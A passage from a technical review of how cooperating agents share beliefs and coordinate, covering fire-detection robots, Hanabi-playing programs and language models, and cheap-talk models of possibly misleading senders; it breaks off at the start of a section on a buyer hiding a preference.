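The second layer checks that the partner will select the same action. For each $h_j$, robot $i$ simulates its partner going through the first layer, which means listing everything that $i$ might have observed, to find the action the partner would select. The chance that the two robots agree is the total probability of the $h_j$ after which the partner selects $a$.

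Suppose a robot in the 2 × 2 example has read "empty". It now gives the right-hand cell a 0.25 probability of fire, so the probability that its partner also read "empty" is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Both should go down if the partner read "empty" and right otherwise, so "both go down" has a 62.5% chance of being the best plan. The partner would reach the same figure whether it read "empty" or "fire", because two "fire" readings also make the cell's state fairly certain, and both should then go down. The robot can therefore be sure that its partner will select the same plan. They both go down without communicating if the threshold is 0.6, but communicate first if it is 0.7.

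But the plan most likely to be best is not always the best choice on average. With the last two columns of the table weighted by 0.625 and 0.375, sending one robot each way removes 0.213 bits of uncertainty, sending both right removes 0.207, and sending both down removes only 0.182. The new rule picks sending both down, which has the lowest average, so it does worse than even VerifyAC, which would accept a different plan. Sending both down gains the team a little when the readings agree but loses much more when they differ. Roth's agents avoid this problem by averaging the value of each action over the possible joint beliefs. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman allow other selection rules, but these take only the probabilities as input, so they can't account for the size of the gains.

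They also multiply the two layers' probabilities to get the chance that both robots select the best action. This is correct if either probability is 1, as in the example, but not in general, because both depend on what the partner observed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the partner has seen something that makes the plan best and also leads it to select that plan, and that otherwise the plan is not best and the partner does not select it. The chance of success is then 60%, but multiplying the two probabilities gives 36%.

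### What the second layer costs

The second layer has to consider every pair of histories that the two robots might have. If robot $i$ has $N_i$ possible unshared histories and its partner has $N_j$, planning $L$ steps ahead takes on the order of

$$N_i \times N_j \times |A|^L \times |S|^L \times |O|^{L-1}$$

operations, where $|A|$, $|S|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of joint actions, states and joint observations.

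The robots can save much of this work if the reward depends only on the state and the actions. The expected total reward of a fixed sequence of actions from a given state then doesn't depend on what anyone has observed. A robot can compute this value once for each state, store the values as the sequence's alpha vector, and reuse the vector for every pair of histories. This reduces the last two factors to $|S|$. For three-step plans in the tiger game, the work per pair falls from 93,312 operations to 1,458.

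After five rounds of listening without sharing observations, each agent in the tiger problem has 32 possible histories, which makes 1,024 pairs. VerifyAC doesn't reduce the number of pairs, but it would check only 32 + 32 = 64 histories, because it determines what each robot would choose from its own data and not what each would infer about the other. Lossless merging would leave six histories per agent, which makes 36 pairs.

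The shortcut does not apply to the fire-detection experiments, because the reward there depends on how uncertain the team is. Those experiments are small enough not to need it. On the largest grid, each robot starts with two unshared binary readings, so there are 16 possible combinations of the two robots' readings.

### When a better action looks worse

Even after the robots have settled on an action, a robot may benefit from its partner's data. It will know more about the fires at the end, and its estimate of how well the action worked will be more accurate. The algorithm therefore makes a separate decision about sharing. It compares the action's value under the robot's own belief with its value under each possible pooled belief, and takes the average size of the difference as a fraction of the former. If the result is above a second threshold, $\delta$, the robots share data. (The printed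 definition has this inequality the wrong way round, but the reported results follow the version given here.)

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman ran the 2 × 2 task 25 times, with an unshared reading of "empty" for each robot. They scored the outcome by the uncertainty left at the end, so scores closer to zero are better:

| Method | Score on first robot's data | Score on second robot's data | Score on pooled data |
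|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | −1.31 ± 0.16 | −1.31 ± 0.16 | −1.31 ± 0.16 |
| Plan on own data, with or without the relaxed check | −1.53 ± 0.17 | −1.55 ± 0.18 | −1.37 ± 0.12 |
| New method, $\delta = 0.15$ | −1.55 ± 0.16 | −1.56 ± 0.17 | −1.31 ± 0.16 |
| New method, $\delta = 0.05$ | −1.36 ± 0.16 | −1.37 ± 0.17 | −1.31 ± 0.16 |

The new method sends both robots down, as full sharing does, while the other methods send both right. The new method scores slightly better on the pooled data, but the intervals overlap almost completely. At $\delta = 0.15$ the robots do not share, and the result scores slightly worse on each robot's own data than if both had gone right. This is expected, because going right was the best plan for each robot's own data. At $\delta = 0.05$ they share, and the scores on their own data improve almost to the level of full sharing.

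The advantage is also specific to this set-up, which Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman chose to show that pooling can change the best action. Both readings are always "empty", so the test leaves out cases where they differ and going down could be a mistake.

A second test, on a 4 × 4 grid, varies the readings. It consists of 75 runs with four planning sessions each, and each robot starts with two unshared observations. All methods that use the first threshold set $\epsilon = 0.8$:

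| Method | Communication | Different choices | Score on each robot's data | Score on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 100% | 0% | −7.44, −7.44 | −7.44 ± 0.40 |
| Plan on own data | 0% | 50% | −7.95, −8.18 | −7.57 ± 0.49 |
| Relaxed check | 12.5% | 25% | −7.89, −7.93 | −7.55 ± 0.46 |
| New method, $\delta = 0.1$ | 12.5% | 25% | −7.89, −8.08 | −7.45 ± 0.42 |
| New method, $\delta = 0.05$ | 62.5% | 25% | −7.76, −7.81 | −7.42 ± 0.39 |

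The new method again comes closest to full sharing on the pooled data, but its lead of about 0.1 over the relaxed check is small compared with intervals of 0.4 or more. With $\delta = 0.05$ it scores slightly above full sharing, but the difference is well within the noise.

The table also shows how weak a probabilistic guarantee can be. With $\epsilon = 0.8$, a robot can accept a plan that has little more than a 20% chance of being best, and the robots still choose differently in a quarter of sessions. Lowering $\delta$ increases communication fivefold without making these disagreements less frequent. The robots send the extra messages after choosing their actions, so the messages improve each robot's knowledge more than they improve agreement.

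### Telling a teammate what it needs to know

The fire-detection robots have the same kind of sensor and can exchange raw readings. In *Where Do You Mean?* (Jian, 2026), robots with different views and abilities communicate in ordinary language. One robot watches from above but cannot move anything. Others can pick up, push or throw objects, and a carrier takes the target to its destination. No robot can finish the task alone, and they are not allowed to send each other coordinates or maps. The observer might say that the target is to the left of the red tree, and the picker has to use its own camera image to work out which tree that is.

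Agreement does not ensure that such teams succeed, either. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) found that letting language-model agents talk reduced conflicts between their actions by 41 to 93 percentage points, but the agents succeeded at their tasks less often than when they coordinated silently. Jian takes this as a reason to give each robot explicit beliefs instead of relying on conversation alone.

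In Jian's design, Task-Relevant Relational Belief Communication, each robot keeps probabilities for where things are, what its teammates are doing and how its own actions are likely to turn out. It also estimates what each teammate knows. This estimate is first-order, meaning it leaves out what the teammate believes about the robot. That avoids the second layer of the fire-detection method, but a robot cannot use the estimate to check that its teammate will predict its choice correctly.

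A robot treats a message as testimony that may be wrong. If $b(x)$ is its belief that the target is at place $x$, it updates to

$$b'(x) \propto b(x)\,\big[\kappa L(x) + (1 - \kappa)\, U(x)\big]^{\alpha}.$$

Here $L(x)$ measures how well the message fits place $x$, $U(x)$ is the value for an uninformative message, and $\kappa$ is the sender's reliability for that kind of message. The exponent $\alpha$ reduces the effect of a message that partly repeats earlier evidence.

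Suppose a picker thinks the target is equally likely to be in either of two places. A message fits the first with $L = 0.9$ and the second with $L = 0.1$, and $U$ is 0.5 for both. If $\kappa = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 1$, the picker's belief in the first place rises to 0.82. If $\alpha = 0.5$, because the message overlaps with something the picker has already heard, the belief rises only to 0.68. Each robot also records which evidence it has used, so that it does not count the same evidence again when it hears a paraphrase.

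A robot chooses between physical actions, messages, questions and silence by comparing the team's expected reward from each, minus any penalty for that choice. It values a message by how much better it expects the team to do than if it stayed silent. It can therefore be worth telling the carrier that the target fell before it was loaded, even though this is bad news.

Jian's separate definition of useful evidence handles bad news incorrectly. It takes the value of the recipient's best action after the message and subtracts the value of its best action before. Suppose a carrier is 90% sure that its basket is loaded. Leaving is worth 10 if the basket is loaded and −5 if it isn't, while stopping to inspect is worth 6 either way. The carrier plans to leave, expecting 8.5. A report from the picker then lowers the carrier's confidence to 10%, so it inspects instead, expecting 6. The definition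 gives the report a value of −2.5. But under the new belief, leaving would have been worth −3.5, so the report improved the decision by 9.5.

The project is in progress and has no comparative results yet. In a scripted simulation, the robots picked up, loaded and delivered two objects, and 59 software tests passed. This shows that the simulated robots can do the physical work, but it does not test the method, because Jian had not yet added the belief and dialogue components. The planned experiments will use at least 50 matched scenes for each main condition. They will compare the full system with versions that always broadcast, always ask, or ask only when uncertain, and with a version that does not estimate what teammates know.

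That last comparison matters because earlier evidence on modelling partners is not encouraging. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, 2026) studied language-model agents that could share what they perceived but not their plans. The agents coordinated better mainly when they could see their partner's state, rather than when they explicitly predicted its next action. This result does not settle whether Jian's estimates will help, because predicting what a partner will do is different from estimating what it knows.

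## Hanabi: what a partner's move reveals

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who hold their cards facing outwards so that each sees every hand but their own. Players can communicate only through their moves, and informative moves are limited, whereas Jian's robots can talk whenever it seems worthwhile.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one pile per colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for every card it adds, up to a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match it. Each hint uses up one of eight tokens, and the team gets a token back when a player discards a card or completes a pile. The team has three lives and loses one whenever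 a player plays a card that doesn't fit. Under the strict rules, the team scores zero if it loses all three lives, but some researchers let it keep its points.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) separates two things that a hint can reveal. If Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is green, he knows that it is green whatever her reasons were, which the paper calls grounded information. If the two have also agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, Bob learns that he can play it. He infers this from Alice's policy, and he can draw the same kind of inference from a discard if she would have acted differently had his cards been different.

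### A coordinator who sees only what everyone sees

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, show how teams that agree on their policies in advance can make this kind of inference without the nested beliefs of an I-POMDP. Alice doesn't have to choose a hint by predicting how Bob will take it, which would depend on what he thinks she means by it, and so on. Their method uses an imaginary coordinator that knows only the common information, which in Hanabi is the piles, the discards, the tokens and all past moves. Because the coordinator can't see Bob's cards, it gives Alice a rule, called a prescription, that assigns a move to every hand Bob might be holding. Alice looks at Bob's hand and makes the assigned move.

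The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state is the state of the world together with every agent's private information, the actions are prescriptions, and the observations are the information that becomes common at each step. The coordinator's belief is a probability distribution over these hidden states. If the agents have no common information, this belief is the occupancy state.

Nobody has to act as the coordinator, because each player can work out the same belief and prescriptions alone, just as Roth's agents all build the same tree. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the team loses nothing by planning this way, since every set of policies for the players corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator with the same expected result, and vice versa.

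The method also reduces the search for a good policy. In the paper's smallest example, two controllers each see one shared bit and one private bit, and choose between two actions. Each controller has 16 possible policies, so there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator instead compares 16 pairs of prescriptions for each of the two values of the shared bit, which takes only 32 comparisons.

But the coordinator still has to choose among whole rules, each of which assigns a move to every piece of private information an agent might have. With $|A|$ moves and $n$ possible pieces of private information, there are $|A|^n$ rules. A Hanabi player with one partner has up to 20 moves and might see any of nearly ten million hands, so the number of rules for a single turn has about 13 million digits.

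### A hand with four possibilities

Suppose that Bob has just one card, which is equally likely to be a red 1, a red 2, a blue 1 or a blue 2. The red pile has its 1 and the blue pile is empty, so he can play the card only if it is a red 2 or a blue 1. Alice can name the card's colour, name its number or discard a card of her own. A rule assigns one of these three moves to each of the four cards Bob might have, so there are 81 rules. Say the coordinator picks the rule that Alice names the colour if Bob can play the card and otherwise discards.

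| Bob's card | Playable? | Alice's move | Cards left if Bob takes the move literally | Cards left if Bob knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | No | Discards | All four | Red 1, blue 2 |
| Red 2 | Yes | Says "red" | Red 1, red 2 | Red 2 |
| Blue 1 | Yes | Says "blue" | Blue 1, blue 2 | Blue 1 |
| Blue 2 | No | Discards | All four | Red 1, blue 2 |

If Alice says "red", Bob can rule out the red 1, because the rule would have had her discard. If $B(f)$ is the public belief that Bob's hand is $f$, and the rule $\gamma$ is followed by the move $u$, the new belief is

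$$B'(f) \propto B(f)\,\mathbf{1}[\gamma(f) = u].$$

The last factor removes every hand for which the rule would have produced a different move. Asmar and Kochenderfer's coordinator prunes its candidates in the same way after a suggestion.

Bob would need two literal hints to know whether to play his card, because each colour and each number fits one playable card and one unplayable card. With the rule, he can always tell from one move, even when Alice discards and gives no hint about his card. Alice can do the same calculation, so she knows what Bob will conclude without modelling his beliefs about her.

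### When sharing makes planning easier

In this example, the meaning of "red" depends on the rule. That makes planning hard in general, because changing a rule now also changes what everyone will believe later. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) studies when a team can avoid this difficulty. Its agents choose both what to tell each other and how to act, and they incur a penalty for the messages.

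How much a partner's action reveals depends on what the other agents already know. A team has a quasi-classical information structure if, whenever one agent's action can affect what a second agent later observes, the second agent also knows what the first one knew when it acted. The action then tells the second agent nothing new about what the first one knew. Agents that share all their observations and actions one step late are an example. By the time anyone interprets a partner's action, the partner's observations are common knowledge too, so the public belief is the same whatever rule the partner was following.

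Liu and colleagues show that problems without this structure are intractable in general. Their algorithms for several kinds of quasi-classical team run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The extra messages have to meet further conditions, or the problem can become hard again, because an agent's choice of what to send can reveal something about what it withheld.

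Hanabi is not one of the tractable cases. Bob sees Alice's move, but he doesn't see the cards in his own hand that she based it on until he plays or discards them. Programs that play the full game therefore have to approximate either the rules or the belief.

### Learning a code

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) approximates both. Its program, BAD, learns two-player Hanabi by trial and error, with no human games to copy, and uses a neural network as the coordinator.

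 In practice, copies of the program play many games together, and training adjusts the network towards rules that led to higher scores.

The network takes the common information, the public belief and one possible hand, and gives a probability for each move, so it never has to list whole rules. The program draws a move separately for every possible hand, which produces a complete rule. Both players use the same random seed, so they draw the same rule and each knows exactly what the other's move means, even while the program is still experimenting.

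The exact public belief would be just as unmanageable, since Foerster and colleagues count $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ possible pairs of hands at the start of a game. BAD stores separate probabilities for each of the ten cards that the players hold. Each card has 26 possibilities (25 kinds, or missing near the end of the game), so the program stores 260 numbers. After a move, it samples thousands of hands from this belief and checks for which of them the rule would have chosen that move. A card becomes less likely if few of the sampled hands that contain it pass the check. The program also corrects for the limited number of copies of each card.

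This factorized belief doesn't capture how cards depend on each other. Suppose a move shows that exactly one of Bob's two newest cards is playable. BAD can give each card a 50% chance of being playable, but multiplying those probabilities wrongly gives a 25% chance that both are playable and a 25% chance that neither is.

Under lenient rules, which let teams that lost all their lives keep their score, BAD averaged 24.17 points, while two similar networks without the inference from moves averaged 23.62 and 23.92. Under the strict rules, BAD averaged 23.92. Because all these scores are close to the maximum, the gain is clearer in the share of perfect games, which rose from 47.5% for the better of the two other networks to 58.6% for BAD. BAD's approximations can still fail on much smaller problems. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) reports that BAD fails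 on at least one game in a suite of miniature versions of Hanabi, while a method that scales less well can find optimal policies.

Some of the conventions that BAD learned are easy to interpret. When one player hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card next in over 80% of cases, although the literal hint may not refer to that card. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information passing between the players came from such conventions, and the rest from literal hints and card counting.

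### Searching through the possible hands

A player that can compute between moves doesn't need a factorized belief. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, start with a complete policy for both players, called the blueprint, and let one player improve on it during the game. Suppose Alice searches and Bob follows the blueprint. She can see his cards, so she only has to list the hands that she herself might hold, of which there are never more than about ten million. The method, SPARTA, then works as follows:

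1. Alice removes every hand that contradicts a hint or the cards she can count.
2. For each remaining hand, she works out what the blueprint would have Bob do if he saw it. If that differs from what he did, she removes the hand.
3. On her own turn, she samples hands from the list. For each possible move, she simulates the rest of the game with both players following the blueprint.
4. She makes the move with the highest average score, provided that it beats the blueprint's choice by more than 0.05 points.

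Lerer and colleagues prove that this cannot lower the expected score, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the number of simulations grows.

Bob can't simply run the same search himself. He would sometimes depart from the blueprint, and Alice, who assumes that he follows it, might rule out the hand she actually holds. For both to search safely, each has to repeat the other's search, with the same random numbers, for every hand the other could have seen, which could mean ten million searches to interpret a single move. The players therefore agree on a limit and postpone this calculation while the list of possible hands exceeds it. A later hint may shorten the list, for example from ten million hands to 100,000. Until the list is short enough, only one player searches.

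These are the two-player scores under the strict rules. SAD is a learning method from 2019 that gives the agents extra information during training instead of computing a public belief:

| Method | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| BAD (2018) | 23.92 | 58.6% |
| SAD (2019) | 24.08 | 56.1% |
| SAD, one player searches (2019) | 24.53 | 71.1% |
| SAD, both players search (2019) | 24.61 | 75.5% |

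Most of the improvement comes from the first searcher, and adding a second takes far more computation. With a hand-written program as the blueprint, a game took about two hours of processor time with one searcher and 90 hours with two. Raising the limit to 10,000 hands let the players search on 86% of turns, but it took about 1,000 times as many simulations as a single searcher, for a gain of less than 0.3 points.

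Listing the hands becomes impractical when players hold more cards. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) replaces the list with a neural network that generates plausible hands. Looking further ahead is also difficult. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) puts the number of joint policies for just two moves, one per player, at about $20^{20}$. It avoids comparing them by retraining the policy network during play. This helped most in a harder version of the game with only two hint tokens.

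A belief network, unlike the explicit list, becomes wrong when a partner's policy changes, because it learns from games in which everyone follows the blueprint. In *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling*, Sokota, Hu and colleagues address this by retraining the network during play. They knew of no successful demonstration of the more obvious remedy, which is to give the network the new policy as an input.

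With three or more players, the highest scores come from a hand-written code. Each possible hint stands for a number. The player giving the hint finds this number by adding up numbers assigned to all the other hands. Each of the other players then subtracts the numbers for the hands they can see, which leaves an instruction about their own hand, so one hint informs everyone else. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists average scores of 24.83, 24.96 and 24.94 for three, four and five players when a program combines this kind of code with search. A player who had not learned the code could not interpret these hints.

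### Playing with strangers

All these programs knew their partners' policies. Assuming the wrong policy can mislead an agent more than assuming none. In the four-card example, suppose Alice is a stranger who names a card's colour when Bob can safely throw the card away. She sees a red 1 and says "red". Bob, who assumes the original rule, becomes certain that he has a red 2, plays the card and loses a life. If he had taken the hint literally, he would have given the red 2 only a 50% chance.

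Programs that learn Hanabi by playing with themselves can end up with different codes, because many codes work equally well. Either "red" or "blue" could mean "play your newest card", and chance decides which one the agents learn in a given training run. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes such conventions as arbitrary handshakes. Zero-shot coordination aims to find learning methods whose independently trained agents can play together the first time they meet. Researchers test this through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method.

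SAD agents do extremely badly on this test, averaging 2.52 points with each other in Hu and colleagues' comparison, against 23.97 with themselves. The drop is partly due to the strict rules, under which a team scores nothing if it misreads enough hints to lose three lives.

An earlier remedy, Other-Play, trains agents to do well even if their partner has swapped the colours around. This rules out codes in which red and blue mean different things, but still allows arbitrary codes based on numbers. Its agents average 21.77 in cross-play, but only 4.05 with a partner that prefers to communicate through colours.

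### Off-belief learning

Hu and colleagues go further and change what a move is taken to mean. In off-belief learning, an agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, but expects everyone to follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. If $\tau^i$ is what agent $i$ has seen, the value it tries to maximise is

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\big].$$

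Here $B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)$ is the agent's belief about the full course of the game so far, $\tau$, on the assumption that everyone played $\pi_0$.

At the first level, Bob interprets Alice's hint as if she had chosen it using $\pi_0$, which picks moves at random. A random player is just as likely to say "red" about a red 1 as about a red 2, so Bob gives each a 50% chance. He uses the literal content of the hint and ignores any reason Alice may have had for choosing it. Alice knows this, so she spends a second hint token to name the number if she wants him to be sure.

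A small game shows why the past and the future need different assumptions. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but a barrier hides it from Bob. She can switch on a light, give up 5 points to remove the barrier, or end the game for 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can stop for half a point or guess the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong.

Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code. They score 10 points with a partner that uses the same code and −10 with one that uses the opposite code. At the first level of off-belief learning, the light means nothing to Bob, so his best response is to stop and take half a point. Removing the barrier earns 5 points (10 − 5), and every independently trained pair finds this solution.

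In an I-POMDP, by contrast, a level-1 agent expects its partner to keep behaving like a level-0 agent in future. If Bob will choose at random, removing the barrier loses Alice nearly five points on average, so she ends the game for 1 point. Hu and colleagues' version of this approach, which they call k-level reasoning in their Hanabi tests, goes directly from that solution to an arbitrary code at higher levels.

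In Hanabi, a neural network first learns the literal belief, meaning how likely each hand is if everyone has played at random. The agent then trains by sampling a hand from this network, simulating its partner's reply as if that hand were real, and learning from the result. Giving an ordinary learning agent the literal belief as an input would not stop it from learning to attach a private code to its moves.

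Repeating the process brings inference back gradually. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level-1 agent, which tends to share facts its partner can use. "Red" would then be a reason to suspect a playable card. These are the two-player results, with Clone Bot, a network trained to imitate human games, as a stand-in for people:

| Method | With itself | With separately trained agents | With Clone Bot |
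|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Agents that use no conventions score about three points lower in self-play than Other-Play agents. By level 4 that gap has almost closed, and agents from different training runs still play well together. Higher levels don't help with every partner, though. With an Other-Play agent that communicates through numbers, the average score falls from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4.

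Hu and colleagues prove that a given $\pi_0$ leads to only one $\pi_1$, so separate training runs should agree apart from errors in learning. The proof requires players to take turns, so it does not determine, for example, which door two tiger agents should open when they act at the same moment. The guarantee also covers only partners that use the same method and the same $\pi_0$. It does not cover play with Clone Bot, where even the best score in the table is more than seven points below what the same agents achieve together.

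### People and larger groups

People also bring conventions to the game, which a program can learn from records of their play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) trains a network to imitate human players, then runs SPARTA with a penalty for deviating from the network's choices. The result scores much higher in self-play than the network alone and predicts human moves at least as well. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses this combination of imitation and search to model players of different abilities, then trains an agent to play well with those models while staying close to human style. The agent performed strongly with real people, which is a more direct test than playing with Clone Bot.

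The number of players is another obstacle. Most Hanabi programs receive the game as a string of bits whose layout depends on how many people are playing, so a program trained for two players cannot process the input from a five-player game. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) describes the game in words instead. Its agent, R3D2, uses a language model to turn the situation and each possible move into lists of numbers, then multiplies the lists together to estimate the move's value. Because moves are described in words, the agent can evaluate a hint to a fourth player in the same way as any other move.

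R3D2 can play in games of two to five players and can learn from games of several sizes at once. It also cooperates with programs trained by other methods, which Sudhakar and colleagues consider a harder test than cross-play between copies of one algorithm. In exchange for this generality, it scores well below the specialised programs when playing with itself, with at least 20 points in games for two, three and four players and about 18 in games for five.

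### Language models

General-purpose language models can play Hanabi without any special training. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 of them, with ten games for each number of players. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, while experienced people score roughly 18 to 23. Models trained to reason at length before answering generally scored above 13, and the others below 10. The models kept their points when they ran out of lives, so the models' averages would be lower under the strict rules that Hu and colleagues used. The leading models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

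Ramesh and colleagues varied how much help the models received. The basic prompt gave them the visible cards and what each player had learned directly from hints. A fuller prompt added strategy advice, an instruction to calculate probabilities, and a list of every colour and number that the hints still allowed for each card. This list is a grounded belief, so the model must still infer anything that a partner's choice of move reveals. The fuller prompt helped the reasoning models in most cases but lowered the scores of nearly all the others.

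In a third version, the models had to keep their own notes on what every player knew and carry them from turn to turn. The strongest models could do this, but not reliably. Two players could also have conflicting notes about the same hand. A public belief avoids this problem because every player computes it from the same information by the same method.

Language models have a clear advantage over programs like SAD when playing with partners that aren't copies of themselves. When Ramesh and colleagues paired a stronger model with a weaker one, the team's score fell between those the two models achieved with copies of themselves. This may be because models trained on similar text share similar ideas about how to play, or because they rely more on literal hints, which need no prior agreement. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

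Results also depend heavily on the set-up. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored six points in two-player games in an earlier benchmark, but 14.2 when Ramesh and colleagues tested it with a simple prompt.

*LLM-Hanabi* (2025) finds that a model's success depends more closely on how well it infers the reason for a partner's hint than on how well it judges what the partner expects it to infer. That fits the common-information approach, in which players who know each other's policy don't need to model deeper layers of beliefs about beliefs. But another language model graded both kinds of inference, so the difference could partly reflect which kind is easier to grade.

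Training on the game also helps. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model with four billion parameters on recorded games and on ratings of individual moves. Its score rose by up to 156%, to within three points of o4-mini, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI.

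## When the sender of a message has its own aims

In Hanabi, Alice has no reason to mislead Bob, because they share one score. Agents that suggest actions to teammates also have no reason to mislead them, so a receiver that knows its partner's policy can safely discard every belief that doesn't fit the suggestion. But a seller or an opponent in a card game may gain by giving the receiver a false belief. The receiver may then learn nothing from a message, even if it understands the sender perfectly.

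### Cheap talk

Suppose the receiver must open one of the two doors in the tiger game. The sender knows where the tiger is and can say "left" or "right". Economists call this cheap talk, because the message affects the payoffs only through what the receiver does next. The receiver gains 10 for the prize and loses 100 for the tiger, and the sender's payoffs are the opposite.

If the receiver is more likely to open the right-hand door after "left" than after "right", the sender will say "left" when the tiger is on the right and "right" when it is on the left. But a receiver that knows this should open the left-hand door after "left", which contradicts the starting assumption. A code in which each word means its opposite fails for the same reason. In a stable outcome, the sender's words therefore can't depend on where the tiger is, so the receiver's belief stays at 0.5.

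Game theorists call this babbling. When one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as babbling, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. A message can still carry information that the receiver has no use for. For example, if the receiver could also listen, at a payoff of −1, it would do so at any belief between 0.1 and 0.9, so the sender would lose nothing by moving the receiver's belief from 0.5 to 0.6. If the two players have identical payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything.

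Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied cases where the sender's and receiver's aims partly agree. They found that when the sender's private information is a number, an equilibrium message reveals only which interval the number lies in.

Suppose the number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to it, the sender wants an action 0.1 higher, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and its ideal. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add 0.1 to every one. But the sender can credibly say whether the number is below or above 0.3. The receiver then chooses 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. With a lower number it prefers 0.15, and with a higher one 0.65, so it has no reason to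 lie.

Lecture slides from Columbia University give the general theorem that each game has a maximum number of intervals, and an equilibrium exists for every number up to that maximum. In this example, a bias of 0.1 allows at most two intervals and a bias of 0.01 allows at most seven. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which is babbling again. So when interests partly agree, a receiver can still narrow its beliefs, but only to one of the intervals.

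### Asking why the sender said it

An equilibrium assumes that the receiver knows the sender's aims. *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) drops this assumption by adding messages to the I-POMDP. In the resulting communicative I-POMDP, an agent chooses to send a message or stay silent along with each physical action. The message is a probability distribution, such as "the tiger is on the left with probability 0.6", and it need not match what the sender believes.

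The receiver updates its belief as in an ordinary I-POMDP, except that it now predicts the message $m$ as well as the action $a_j$. For a sender of type $\theta_j$, which covers both its beliefs and its payoffs, the prediction is

$$\Pr(m, a_j \mid \theta_j) \propto \exp\big[\lambda\, U_{\theta_j}(m, a_j)\big].$$

Here $U_{\theta_j}$ is the total reward that this type expects from the message and action, and $\lambda$ measures how reliably it picks the best option. The receiver thus considers whether each type of sender would have gained by sending this message.

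Gmytrasiewicz works through a team tiger game in which hearing is 60% accurate and both agents are known to be sincere. After one growl from the left, each believes with probability 0.6 that the tiger is there, and tells the other so. If agent $i$ then hears a growl from the left again, its belief rises to 0.77, the same as after three such growls without messages. If all growls come from the left, the messages let $i$ reach 0.94 at the fifth time step instead of the eighth.

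The update also avoids counting evidence twice. The partner's second message gives a probability of 0.77, but $i$ knows that this figure already takes into account the first growl $i$ heard. After hearing another growl from the left, $i$ moves to 0.88. Treating the message as independent evidence would have moved it to 0.94.

Suppose $i$ thinks there is an 80% chance that the sender is a friend, which reports what it heard, and a 20% chance that it is an enemy, which reports the opposite. If the tiger is on the left, the sender reports "left" with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If $i$ initially assigns probability 0.5 to the tiger being on the left, a report of "left" should raise that probability only to 0.56. If friend and enemy were equally likely, $i$ should ignore the report. Agent $i$ can also learn slowly about the sender by comparing reports with its own observations. If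 $i$ hears a growl from the right after the report of "left", the probability that the sender is a friend falls only from 80% to 79%.

An enemy that reasons about the receiver would not follow such a fixed rule. Gmytrasiewicz suggests that an agent can protect itself by nesting beliefs more deeply or planning further ahead than the liar, but leaves a full treatment of deception to later work.

The nested models end with a literal listener, which has no model of the sender and so can't consider its motives. It mixes the message into its belief $b$ using a fixed weight $\beta$:

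$$b' = (1 - \beta)\, b + \beta m.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a literal listener adopts the sender's reported belief as its own, which can mislead it even when the sender is honest. For example, a listener that has heard three growls from the left assigns probability 0.77 to the tiger being there. If an honest partner reports 0.6 after hearing one separate growl from the left, the listener lowers its probability to 0.6, although the report is further evidence for the left. *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs* (Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz, 2023) instead proposes a Bayesian update for this listener, approximated with a particle filter.

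### A buyer who hides a preference

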